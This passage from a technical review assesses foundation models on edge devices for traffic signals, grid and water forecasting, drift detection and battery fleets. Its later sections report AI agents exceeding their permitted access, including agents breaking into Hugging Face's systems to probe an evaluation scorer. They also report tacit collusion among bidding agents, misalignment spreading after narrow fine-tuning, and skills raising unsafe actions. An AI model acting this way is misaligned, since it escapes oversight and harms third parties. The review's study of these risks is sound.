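Advocates of general models at the edge expect broad pretraining to help most with events that a narrow controller was not trained on. *ReasonLight* (Pang, Wang et al., 2026) tested this in simulations of two real junctions, one in Hong Kong and one in Massy, France. A reinforcement-learning controller, trained only on routine traffic, proposes the next signal phase from sensor data. A vision-language model describes the camera images. A language model then uses this description, the traffic rules and a summary of the sensor data to keep or replace the proposal. If the junction does not allow the replacement phase at that moment, the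 software carries out the original proposal.

| Average wait | Controller alone | With foundation models |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicles, Hong Kong | 13.22 s | 1.50 s |
| Emergency vehicles, Massy | 12.27 s | 2.53 s |
| Other vehicles, Hong Kong | 11.51 s | 12.73 s |
| Other vehicles, Massy | 10.77 s | 12.93 s |
| Hong Kong with one approach blocked | 20.51 s | 16.67 s |

A blocked approach is a clear example of how the meaning of an input can change. The sensors show a growing queue, so the controller gives it a green light, but nothing can move. The foundation models could detect the barrier and give the green time to other roads. Other drivers waited a little longer when ambulances were present, though much of the extra delay seems to come from letting the ambulances through. With no emergency vehicles in the Hong Kong simulation, the average wait was 11.05 seconds.

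It is less clear that pretraining caused the improvement. The controller alone had no camera, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the foundation model from that of the added camera. A small detector trained to recognise ambulances and barriers might have helped the same controller as much, but Pang and colleagues did not test one. In Hong Kong, emergency vehicles waited only 5.17 seconds under another reinforcement-learning controller that also had no camera, so the 13.22-second baseline was easy to beat.

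The model's instructions also mattered a great deal. When it had no guidelines on what to prioritise, emergency vehicles in Hong Kong waited 11.33 seconds. Guidelines that covered serving emergency vehicles and avoiding blocked movements cut this to 4.67 seconds, and also telling the model to reason through the options in order cut it to 1.50 seconds. The system hadn't been trained on these events, but someone had anticipated them. The result is therefore good evidence that a foundation model can apply a general instruction to a scene it hasn't been trained on, and weaker evidence about events that nobody foresaw. Pang and colleagues report that each decision took about 4 seconds, and they do not mention compression or edge hardware.

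### Forecasts without local training

A time-series foundation model can forecast "zero-shot", meaning without any training on the series in question. *CLOUDADV* (2026), a study of demand for cloud computing, makes the main argument for using one when conditions drift, which is that the model has no locally fitted parameters to become stale. It takes recent history as input, so after residents install solar panels, the lower noon demand appears in that input within days. A local model that relies on an old relation between weather and load has to be retrained.

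Live forecasts for European power markets give this argument some support. *EnergyBench* (2026) compares foundation models with LightGBM, a conventional method that combines many small decision trees. When LightGBM had only 28 days of training data, four of the five foundation models that could use weather forecasts had a lower overall error, and the fifth matched it. LightGBM was the most accurate on wind but did particularly badly on load, because 28 days were too few to learn how load responds to the weather. A version trained on two years of data did about as well overall as the foundation models, though the two versions of LightGBM overlapped for only 18 days. Because the forecasts were live, the models cannot have seen the answers in pretraining. *TS-Fault* (2026) points out that with older public datasets, it is hard to tell whether a strong score reflects memorisation.

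Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, varied the amount of local data more systematically. They trained or fine-tuned models on 2017 records of the Texas grid and tested them on months from 2018. The table shows the average error of day-ahead load forecasts as a percentage of peak load. TimesFM (about 200 million weights) and TTM (about 1 million) are foundation models. The other three learned only from the Texas data.

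| Model | No local data | 20% of the training year | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 7.77 | 5.11 | 3.75 | 2.82 |
| TTM | 12.25 | 5.34 | 3.88 | 3.10 |
| TimeXer | – | 6.42 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| LSTM | – | 9.15 | 5.65 | 3.76 |
| CNN | – | 8.40 | 5.22 | 3.62 |

Za'ter and Hodge call the zero-shot errors far too high for grid operations. Pretraining helped most when local data were scarce. With a full year of data, the best local model was about as accurate as TTM and slightly less accurate than TimesFM. Za'ter and Hodge's results for solar, wind and load do not support their claim that foundation models often do better with 20% of the data than the LSTM and CNN do with all of it. For load, TimesFM needed about 60% of the data to match the LSTM trained on all of it.

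The experiments ran on data-centre processors, but these forecasters would fit on a small board without compression. At 16 bits per weight, TimesFM takes about 0.4 GB and TTM about 2 MB. Leaving them uncompressed therefore takes little extra memory and avoids the rounding errors that are a concern with compressed language models.

An operator has few alternatives to a general model for a new site with no records. Za'ter and Hodge withheld about 45% of the wind and solar sites from training, and every model did worse on the withheld sites. Foundation models such as TimesFM had the smallest increase in error for solar.

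The amount of local data a classical model needs to outperform a pretrained one varies widely. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compared pretrained and classical forecasters on 30 datasets. The pretrained models stayed ahead on 16, while classical methods won on six with at most 5% of the training data and on another eight once they had 20% or more. The study concludes that operators cannot predict how much data a classical method will need to win and have to measure it. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) similarly summarises recent benchmarks as showing that general pretrained models are competitive with finely tuned specialised models but do not beat them.

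Most of these comparisons test how models handle the ordinary passage of time or a shortage of data. They do not measure which of two trained models recovers sooner after a permanent change in the relation between weather and load. There seem to be no comparisons on water demand.

### Failure on an ordinary Saturday

In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) came closer to testing a change in conditions. They gave the foundation models Chronos-2 and TimesFM traffic data from Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and San Diego, without training them on local data. They then compared each model's error on weekdays and weekends, at peak and off-peak hours, and on two sets of sensors in different places. In seven of the nine comparisons, the change in conditions did not make the forecasts worse.

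The San Diego weekends were one of the two exceptions. Chronos-2's error was 29% higher than on weekdays and TimesFM's was 8% higher, although the TimesFM increase could be due to chance. The table shows errors on those weekends in vehicles per 15 minutes. Graph WaveNet is a neural network that learns from the local road sensors.

| Forecaster | Average weekend error |
|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, trained on all days | 16.21 |
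| Historical average | 21.57 |
| TimesFM | 23.82 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on weekdays only | 24.67 |
| Chronos-2 | 26.14 |

A simple historical average beat both foundation models. The local network did much better than the average, but only when its training data included weekends. Bishi and colleagues trained it on two samples of equal size, and the error was 15.35 with weekends and 29.27 without. Local training helps with conditions that appear in the local data, but a network trained without weekend data may be no better than a general model.

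The error of Chronos-2 was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. The length of the input may explain some of this. The models received 512 readings, which cover 128 hours, or just over five days. At eight o'clock on a Saturday morning, that reaches back only to the start of Monday, so the input contained no earlier Saturday to copy. By Sunday, it contained one weekend day. An input of several weeks might help, but Bishi and colleagues tried only shorter ones, and a longer input would need more memory and processing on an edge device. Input length cannot be the whole explanation, because the inputs for Los Angeles and the Bay Area covered less than two days and the models had no such failure on weekends there.

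A common way to monitor drift is to measure how far the distribution of new readings has moved from the old one and treat a large distance as a warning. This method would have missed the problem in San Diego, where weekends had the smallest distance of the three changes but were the only one that made the forecasts worse. Off-peak hours had the largest distance, and the forecasts improved.

The explanation is partly mathematical. Both models rescale their input by its own average and spread, make a forecast, then reverse the rescaling. For any positive number a and any number b, this gives:

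forecast from (a × readings + b) = a × (forecast from the original readings) + b

If a new flow meter reads 3% higher than the old one, then a = 1.03 and b = 0. Once the input contains only readings from the new meter, the forecast is also 3% higher and fits the new readings as well as before, although a measure of the distance between old and new readings would still show a change. These models are therefore well protected against simple changes of level or scale in the inputs, an advantage over a model that uses fixed averages from its training data. The rescaling does not protect against changes in the shape of the day, such as a Saturday without a morning rush.

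Rapid changes within a day cause similar trouble. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested three foundation models on traffic speeds. The average error was about 3 mph overall but reached 11 mph when traffic was switching between free flow and congestion. The models' prediction ranges also became too narrow, and those that should have contained the true speed 90% of the time did so as little as 55% of the time. The overall average hid these failures because free-flowing traffic makes up most of the data, but signal controllers need the forecast most during the transitions.

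*Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its experiments, two such models expected recent conditions to last longer than they did, and failed suddenly when a series switched from one pattern to another.

### Where the 99% figure for fog comes from

*LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems* (Pasandideh and Rettberg, 2026) reports a 99% rise in localisation error under fog. The tested model was ResNet-18, a small image network that finds the centre of a lane for a small wheeled robot. Pasandideh and Rettberg do not report compressing it. They used a language model and an image generator only to create the test images, so the result is not strong evidence against running large models on edge devices.

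Pasandideh and Rettberg started with 796 photographs taken on a physical track. A language model wrote descriptions of faults such as fog, rain and poor light, and an image generator redrew the photographs to match. In the worst fog, the network's position error, measured relative to the image, rose from about 0.105 to 0.209, a 99% increase. Only 31% of its predictions were within 0.10 of the correct position.

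Some of the increase in error may come from the generator rather than the fog. The generator redraws the whole frame, so it may have moved or blurred the lane itself. Even the mildest published conditions raised the error by 71%, to about 0.180. Redrawing the photographs without adding any fault would have been a useful control.

The figures are also inconsistent. On clean images, the network left about 15% of the variation in lane position unexplained. If its error had doubled on the same photographs, that share would have quadrupled to about 60%, because the measure uses squared errors. Pasandideh and Rettberg report about 25% for the foggy images. The clean and foggy results therefore probably come from different photographs or different calculations, and the 99% figure is not a reliable before-and-after comparison.

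Better evidence would come from real roadside cameras in bad weather. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Mobility*, collected road-camera images from across Singapore, by day and night and in varied weather, to train and test vision-language models. They removed blurry and blank images caused by technical problems. This is sensible for training data, but a wet lens or failing camera produces such images, so a good score on this collection would not show that a model can handle them.

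### Detecting drift with a running sum

Since a change in the inputs is a poor guide to harm, an operator can monitor the forecast errors directly. A CUSUM test, short for "cumulative sum", adds up small errors that keep pointing the same way. After each reading, the software divides the error by its usual size (its standard deviation) and updates two sums:

z = (actual demand − forecast) ÷ usual error

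high sum = the larger of 0 and (previous high sum + z − 0.5)

low sum = the larger of 0 and (previous low sum − z − 0.5)

It raises an alarm when either sum exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 each time returns the sums towards zero when the errors are only random.

*Proportional integral derivative booster for neural networks-based time-series prediction* (2025) reports that water demand in a residential district of about 13,000 people in Changzhou, China, averages 81.4 cubic metres every 15 minutes, or about 326 an hour. Suppose a forecaster's usual error there is 20 cubic metres an hour, and a burst pipe leaks the same amount. Demand then exceeds the forecast by one usual error on average. If the next three hourly errors are 30, 10 and 26 cubic metres, z is 1.5, 0.5 and 1.3, and the high sum rises from zero to 1.0, stays there, then rises to 1.8. It grows by about 0.5 per reading on average, so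 it takes roughly ten hours to reach 5.

Siegmund's approximation, a standard formula for this test, gives the average number of readings before one of the sums reaches a threshold h:

average readings = (e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) ÷ (2d²)

Here b = h + 1.166, and d is the shift minus 0.5, with the shift measured in usual errors. With h = 5 and a shift of 1, d is 0.5 and the formula gives 10.3 readings. With no shift, d is −0.5 and the formula gives 938. Either sum can raise a false alarm, so the average time between false alarms is half of 938, or 469 readings. More exact calculations give about 465.

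For one district, a false alarm every 19 days is tolerable. With 10,000 devices taking hourly readings, it means about 21 false alarms an hour, or more than 500 a day. Raising the threshold reduces them sharply and delays detection by only a few hours, as the same formula shows:

| Threshold | Hours to detect a shift of one usual error | Hours between false alarms, one device | False alarms from 10,000 devices |
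|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 469 | 21 an hour |
| 8 | 16 | about 9,600 | 1 an hour |
| 10 | 20 | about 70,700 | 1 every 7 hours |

Real fleets would probably raise more false alarms than this. The formula assumes that each error is independent of the last, but a hot afternoon can push demand above the forecast for several hours in a row. The heat would affect the whole city, so many devices could raise alarms together.

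Running this test on the device could avoid a delay in the data. *A Novel Deep Neural Network Architecture for Real-Time Water Demand Forecasting* (2025), which uses data from the same Changzhou districts, explains that actual demand reaches the database only at the end of each day. A control room that relied on the database could learn of the burst pipe many hours late. A device beside the meter could update the sums every hour and would need to store only a few numbers.

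An alarm may go off because a pipe has burst, a technician has replaced the meter, or the forecasting model is out of date, and the alarm alone does not show which. Only an out-of-date model is a reason to retrain.

### Why devices struggle to correct themselves

Retraining needs labels, which are the correct answers that a model learns from. A demand forecaster gets them automatically, because the meter eventually records the actual demand, but a person has to label the images for a vision-language model at a junction, for example by deciding whether a lorry had really stalled. Labels are scarcest during extreme events, when they matter most. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) notes that these events provide few informative examples, that labels may arrive late, and that rapid updates can make a model unstable.

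Training also takes far more memory than running a model. A common method needs about 16 bytes per weight, because it stores each weight at two precisions, along with its gradient and two running averages. A 7-billion-weight model therefore needs 112 GB and a 1-billion-weight model 16 GB, before counting the training examples. TimesFM needs about 3.2 GB, so an 8 GB board might be able to train it overnight. Developers can instead freeze a large model and train a small set of added weights, but the device still has to hold the whole model and its intermediate results.

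Compressed weights are also awkward to update. If a device stores a weight in steps of 0.05, a training update of 0.001 disappears when the weight is rounded again. The device therefore has to keep a more precise copy of any weights it trains, which uses up memory that compression saved.

An operator could send the data to a data centre and retrain the model there, but would then have to deliver the new version safely to every site. Both steps need a network connection, and a weak connection may be why the operator chose an edge device. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, list limited communications among the main obstacles to running such models on robots and similar machines. They also list the gradual loss of sensor calibration and clock accuracy over long deployments, which retraining on data from the same faulty sensor would not correct.

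A device that can retrain its model may make it worse. Bishi and colleagues tried a method that adjusts Chronos-2 slightly for each new input, after preparing it on weekday data. It improved the model's score on weekdays by 13.1%, but raised the weekend error in San Diego from 26.14 to 27.80. An operator who tested the update only on weekdays would have missed the problem. A meter that retrains on its latest month of readings runs a similar risk with the seasons, since a model adjusted throughout the summer may forecast the first cold week badly.

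Retraining can also hide a fault. If a leak grows slowly and the device retrains the model every night, the model's forecasts rise to include the extra flow. The forecast errors stay small and the CUSUM test never raises an alarm. Where the model controls equipment, it also influences its own training data. A model that schedules a home battery changes the load that the meter records, and retraining then treats that load as if the household alone had produced it.

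These changes accumulate over years of service. *Evaluating Temporal Plasticity in Foundation Time Series Models for Incremental Fine-tuning* (2025) raises the concern that a model may gradually lose its ability to learn from new data, so that developers periodically have to retrain it from scratch. Each device would also end up with a slightly different model, so a safety test on one would no longer cover the rest.

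An operator can limit the damage by keeping the original model on the device and testing every update against a fixed set of cases, including weekends, cold spells and known faults. For San Diego, Bishi and colleagues found a simpler remedy, which was to use the timestamp to select Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average at weekends. This reduced the weekend error to 21.57 without changing any weights. Timestamp switching works only for changes that appear in the calendar, and only if the device's clock is right.

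Small models are much easier to retrain safely. In *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025), a linear model refitted every 200 time steps beat all six foundation models tested. Each refit used all the data collected so far, so the model did not have to forget old conditions to learn new ones. Even a modest device can store the data this requires, since a year of hourly readings is 8,760 numbers, or about 35 kilobytes. However, the study's data came from cloud computing, and newer foundation models might do better.

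## Can harm arise that nobody built in or provoked?

Home batteries that each work correctly can create a new peak in demand when they all respond to the same price. A British field experiment recorded such a peak, which can occur without a foundation model. Language models add other risks. For example, bad behavior learned in training on one subject can spread to others, and chat tests have found this in models small enough for an edge device. There appears to be no documented case of a foundation model on an edge device causing unprovoked harm in a traffic, energy or water system, but this is weak evidence of safety because so few of these models have any control over equipment.

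### Four mechanisms

People often use "emergent" for several problems that have different causes and need different tests.

| Mechanism | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A model that summarises pump alarms reports a restart that never happened | The output has no basis in the input |
| Missing limit | A model told to shorten queues cuts the time pedestrians have to cross | The output serves the goal, but the goal leaves something out |
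| Spreading habit | A model trained on careless maintenance notes gives careless advice about live cables | Training on one subject changes answers on another |
| Acting alike | 20,000 batteries start charging in the same minute | Each device keeps to its limits, but the total is too large |

An engineer can catch the invented restart by comparing the summary with the alarm log. The same comparison would not reveal the problem with the batteries, because every device's record would be accurate.

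### Invented facts and commands

A language model generates text by choosing tokens that are likely to follow the earlier ones, so it can write a sentence that is plausible but false. Suppose a pumping station's log shows that ten pumps raised alarms and nine of them restarted. A model summarizing the log could say that all ten restarted, and the operator might then not send a crew to the tenth.

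Some invented commands are easier to catch than others. If a model is supposed to close valve V-12 but writes V-112, the controller can reject the request because no such valve exists. If the model writes V-21 instead, and the station has a V-21, the request looks valid. Catching that error requires knowing what V-21 does and whether closing it makes sense at that moment.

### A goal with something missing

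Suppose a road is 14 metres wide and the signal gives pedestrians 12 seconds to cross. Someone walking at 1.2 metres a second needs 11.7 seconds. The city asks a model to shorten vehicle queues, and the model proposes cutting the crossing time to 7 seconds and giving the other 5 to cars. If one car per lane passes every 2 seconds, 2.5 more cars per lane get through in each cycle, or 100 more an hour with 40 cycles. The queues shrink and the model's score improves, but the pedestrian has crossed only 8.4 of the 14 metres when the time runs out.

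A signal controller with a fixed minimum crossing time would reject a model's proposal to go below it. Such a proposal causes harm only if the limit is missing from both the model's instructions and the controller. This is more likely for limits that engineers never had to write down, such as not sending all diverted traffic past a school.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated electricity-market bidders that learned by trial and error. In some cases the bidders kept prices above the competitive level in ways that suggest tacit collusion, although nobody had instructed them to collude. The bidders were reinforcement-learning programs, not language models.

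Language models can behave similarly. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded for 30 rounds in a simulated metals market. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages. Mixing different models did not always reduce collusion, so buying from several vendors may not prevent it.

A prompt can easily leave out a necessary limit, as in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), which simulates households trading electricity with one another. Each prompt contains the model's role, the reserve prices, the type of auction, the results of the last ten rounds and an instruction to bid "to maximize your surplus over future rounds". The template includes nothing about the load on the local grid and no rule against collusion. This example illustrates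 the gap but is not evidence of harm, and the bidder, gpt-5-mini, is not an edge model.

In 2026, agents at AI laboratories also went beyond what their developers had permitted. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber security evaluation in July. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. These were large models running in data centres, and their task was already to test cyber security, so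 the incidents do not show that a small model in a signal cabinet would do the same.

### Habits that spread after fine-tuning

An operator might fine-tune a model on its own manuals and maintenance notes to teach it about the local equipment. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour much more widely, which they named emergent misalignment. After they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers with hidden security flaws, it began to give violent answers to questions unrelated to programming. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known 20% rate of such answers came from eight questions Betley's team picked afterwards for being interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

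Training on material other than code can also cause broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports this result in GPT-4o after training on wrong advice in each of several fields. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and an operator's reviewer is more likely to miss subtle errors in a file of maintenance notes. But these training sets consisted of wrong answers, whereas most entries in a real maintenance archive should be correct.

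It is unclear whether small models are less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, from 4 to 671 billion weights, on insecure code, twice each. Only two models became misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. The 4-billion-weight model and one of the 8-billion-weight models showed almost no effect, but another 8-billion-weight model scored worse on a truthfulness test after both runs. When they used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, although some of the test questions were about safety and harm.

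Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of harmful or misleading material and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on questions outside each set's subject. They scored each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

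For example, if a model gave invented answers 20% of the time before training and its shift was 0.27, the rate after training would be 0.20 + 0.27 × 0.80, or about 42%. The table shows average shifts over the 13 sets and the change in a separate score for general ability.

| Model (billions of weights) | All behaviours | Invented answers | Dangerous content | General ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
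| Gemma 3 (4) | 0.217 | 0.271 | 0.105 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 0.236 | 0.320 | 0.172 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.083 | +1.3 |
| Ministral 3 (14) | 0.565 | 0.730 | 0.643 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3.8 (27) | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 4 (31) | 0.079 | 0.001 | 0.032 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 0.197 | 0.262 | 0.088 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 0.306 | 0.406 | 0.275 | −1.7 |

At about 4.5 bits per weight, the two smallest models would take up 2.3 and 4.5 GB and fit on an 8 GB board. Both invented more answers after training. The smallest also lost general ability, so some of its new errors may reflect lost knowledge rather than a learned tendency to invent answers. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each set and used AI judges to score the answers. The researchers suggest that Qwen3.8 hardly changed because their training method affected only part of its unusual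 design, so its score is not good evidence that the model is resistant.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. When Domingues and colleagues used Betley's eight questions, training on insecure code also had no effect on the models in the table. Training on other material, such as false or flattering answers, caused much larger shifts. An operator should therefore pay at least as much attention to the content of the training data as to the size of the model. Neither study tested a model with fewer than 4 billion weights, although models of about 1 billion are the easiest to fit on the cheapest boards.

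### Predicting and limiting the spread

The spread is partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe advice in one field, then measured unsafe advice in others. For each pair of fields, the results from all five models lay close to one line:

Φ⁻¹(unsafe rate in the new field) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(unsafe rate in the trained field)

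Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.6. If half of a model's answers in the trained field are unsafe, the formula predicts −1 for the new field, which is 16%. If 84% are unsafe, it predicts −0.4, which is 34%. The predictions were less accurate for a model not used to fit the line, and they require test questions in both fields.

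Developers can reduce the spread by updating only the later layers of a model. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, β was 0.63 if they updated the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated the last three. Common ways of restraining training made little difference.

Stopping training early can also help. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training on insecure code. In five of the seven runs that led to misalignment, they found an earlier copy that had learned at least 90% of the task and was not yet misaligned. They found no such copy when training on medical advice, because the unsafe answers were too close to the task.

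Adding a few good examples afterwards may not repair a misaligned model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, misaligned a 14-billion-weight model with risky financial advice and appeared to repair it with 40 good examples. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the quick repair largely disappeared when they made the lengths similar. The misalignment also had little effect on the model's results in a standard test of harmful requests, because the model mostly gave harmful answers to harmless questions. An operator who tested a fine-tuned model only with harmful requests, as in the studies of compression, could therefore miss the change.

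### Added skills

Developers can also give a model new abilities without training it, by adding written instructions called skills. A skill for a water company might list which valves to open when flushing a main, in what order, and what to do if one sticks. The software looks up the skills that match a request and adds them to the model's input.

In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills that contain no harmful instructions make models act less safely. They gave five models the same requests with and without skills, in simulated households, online services and computer tasks. The table shows averages over the five models.

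| Setting | Harmless tasks completed, without → with skills | Harmful requests that led to an unsafe action, without → with skills |
|---|---|---|
| Household | 64% → 72% | 55% → 71% |
| Online services and other tools | 65% → 75% | 25% → 31% |
| Computer tasks | 32% → 45% | 49% → 58% |

Both rates rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points across the three settings. In one household test, the researchers asked a model to microwave a mobile phone. Without skills, the model recognised the hazard and refused, but with them it recognised the hazard and still put the phone in and turned the microwave on.

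The step-by-step instructions in the skills seem to cause much of the harm. Skills that matched the request led to unsafe actions in 53.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for skills chosen at random and 39.1% for unrelated text of the same length. When one of the models received matching skills without these instructions, it took fewer unsafe actions in all three settings. Refining the skills over 100 rounds with feedback from harmless tasks helped the models complete more of those tasks but also led them to take more unsafe actions, so developers cannot rely on ordinary refinement to fix the problem.

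The study measured unsafe actions only after harmful requests, so it does not show that skills cause harm without provocation. But requests like the household ones could plausibly arise in a pumping station, where a tired technician might ask for something dangerous without meaning harm. The results suggest that a flushing skill would make the model more likely to carry out such a request.

The four open models in the study have roughly 20 to 30 billion weights. At 4.5 bits per weight, they would take up 11 to 17 GB, which is too much for an 8 GB board but would fit easily on a 64 GB one.

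### Twenty thousand batteries

Suppose 20,000 homes each have a battery that can charge at up to 5 kW, and software in each home reads the same electricity price. At midnight the price falls, and every battery starts to charge:

20,000 × 5 kW = 100,000 kW = 100 MW

Batteries can respond within seconds, so if their clocks are synchronized, the grid has to supply another 100 MW almost at once. If the batteries were discharging at full power just before midnight, the swing is 200 MW. Each battery stays within its 5 kW limit, and a conventional controller beside it would allow the command.

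A random delay of up to 15 minutes would slow this to about 22 batteries a second, or 0.11 MW a second. In a 2018 field test described in *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems*, researchers held back a group of heat pumps and then released them all at noon, which caused a surge of 64.8 kW. Releasing them one after another kept the surge below 32.6 kW. For batteries, a short delay makes the jump more gradual but does not lower the peak. A 10 kWh battery that loses about a tenth of the energy while charging takes about 2.2 hours to charge at 5 kW, so all 20,000 would still be charging after 15 minutes.

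The first place to suffer may be the transformer that serves a few streets. Hirth, an energy economist, gives a formula for it in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks* (2026):

new peak = other demand at that hour + number of batteries × rated power

Suppose 50 of the batteries share a transformer where demand is 60 kW at midnight and has never exceeded 200 kW. If they all charge at midnight at 5 kW each, demand reaches 60 + 50 × 5 = 310 kW, 55% above the old peak. Only 29 batteries would be enough to pass 200 kW.

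Real batteries have behaved this way. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) reviews 19 studies of home batteries and the local grid, and nearly all of them find a new peak of this kind. The only field experiment among them covered 708 installations in low-income British homes, where electricity was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. Household imports from the grid peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% higher than the evening peak had been before the batteries were installed.

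Hirth argues that the 18 simulations exaggerate the problem because they all treat the price as fixed. When many batteries charge in the cheapest hour, they raise the price in that hour, and some of the charging moves to other hours. In his simulation of Germany with batteries in half of households, the local peak rose by 83% with fixed prices but fell by 6% when prices could respond.

His analytical model explains the difference. Batteries across the country fill the nightly dip in national demand (after subtracting wind and solar power) until the price is level. For a V-shaped dip, the result for one local grid is:

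local charging = s × √(r × E)

Here E is the energy that all flexible storage in the country absorbs during the dip, s is the local grid's share of it, and r is how steeply demand rises on each side of the dip. In Hirth's German example, 50 batteries of 8 kWh share a transformer and E is 136 GWh, so s is about 0.0000029. If r is 5 GW an hour, the country's storage fills the dip to a depth of √(5 × 136), or about 26 GW, and the local share is about 77 kW. With fixed prices, the 50 batteries would charge at their full 4 kW each, or 200 kW in total.

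A fleet with identical software might not get this benefit. The formula assumes that charging is spread evenly over the batteries once the price is level, but at that point no hour is better than another. Hirth notes that if one hour becomes slightly cheaper, identical batteries all move to it, and charging can then flip back and forth between hours. Copies of one forecasting model given the same price and weather data would probably pick the same hour too. Differences between households would spread out their choices somewhat. None of these battery studies tested foundation models.

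The 20,000 batteries are also too few to move a national price on their own. At 10 kWh each, they hold 200 MWh, about 0.15% of the storage in the German example. If their operator sends them its own signal, or their tariff sets a cheap period months ahead, the price cannot change in response to their charging, and the first formula applies. The studies mostly concern charging over hours, so they are better evidence for the new peak than for a 100 MW jump within seconds.

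Learned controllers can shift a peak in the same way. In the simulation in *MARL-iDR* (2023), they lowered household demand during the original peak of 102.7 kW, but then caused a second peak of 90.7 kW, above the target, at about seven in the evening. The incentives to save power had stopped after the first peak. A simpler method that did not plan ahead avoided the second peak.

Researchers have started to simulate language models in this role, but with other aims. *LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids* (de Curtò, 2026) simulates a model that asks households to change their electricity use, and studies how to gain their cooperation. About half cooperated before the model tried to influence them. If the model succeeded and most households moved their demand to the same hour, that could create a new peak.

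### Are these ordinary specification errors?

Engineers knew about some of these problems long before foundation models. *GridLAB-D* (2014) describes thermostats that bid for electricity every five minutes. In simulation, a slight error in how they calculated their bids could make power demand oscillate. Engineers could correct this like any other mistake in a specification, just as they could add a minimum crossing time to a traffic signal model's instructions.

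*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) makes a similar case about fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to questions that the original model represented internally as closer to the fine-tuning data. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. On this account, fine-tuning causes an ordinary generalisation error that developers can anticipate, and does not create a hidden evil character.

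This reply is largely right about the batteries and the crossing time, where a known limit would prevent the harm. It is weaker for language models, because an engineer can list every command a relay may send but not every sentence a model may write. A correlation of that size also leaves many harmful answers unexplained, and using it requires knowing fairly well what operators will ask.

A model that only describes or forecasts has fewer ways to do harm. A time-series foundation model outputs only a forecast, so it cannot invent a valve number or follow a dangerous procedure. Developers can restrict a language model in a similar way. In *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026), a language model sets only the bounds of a simulated local electricity market, other programs trade within those bounds, and a separate layer enforces the physical limits of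 the grid. A badly chosen bound could still push many households in the same direction, but the separate layer might stop the result.

The restriction protects best when one model informs one person who can check its output, and least when thousands of devices act automatically on the same forecast. Even an accurate forecast of cheap electricity at midnight could then make all 20,000 batteries start charging at once.

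## Can a small device answer in time?

A language model on a small edge device usually takes several seconds to write a sentence or two. That is far too slow for a protective relay and sometimes too slow for a traffic signal, but fast enough for a pumping schedule. In one comparison, a data centre answered eight to ten times faster than the device, even including the network delay. Speed is therefore a weak reason to run language models at the edge, and a stronger one is that they can keep working when the connection fails.

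### When a correct answer comes too late

Equipment and traffic keep moving while the model computes, so a correct answer can be out of date by the time it arrives. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) states that, in safety-related uses generally, a prediction must be correct and arrive within its time limit.

Suppose a model in a signal cabinet produces 15 tokens a second and needs 60 tokens to describe a hazard. The answer takes 4 seconds, and in that time a car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres. A warning that the car will run a red light would probably arrive after the car has crossed the junction.

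The table compares this answer with typical deadlines.

| Job | Typical time available | Is 4 seconds fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
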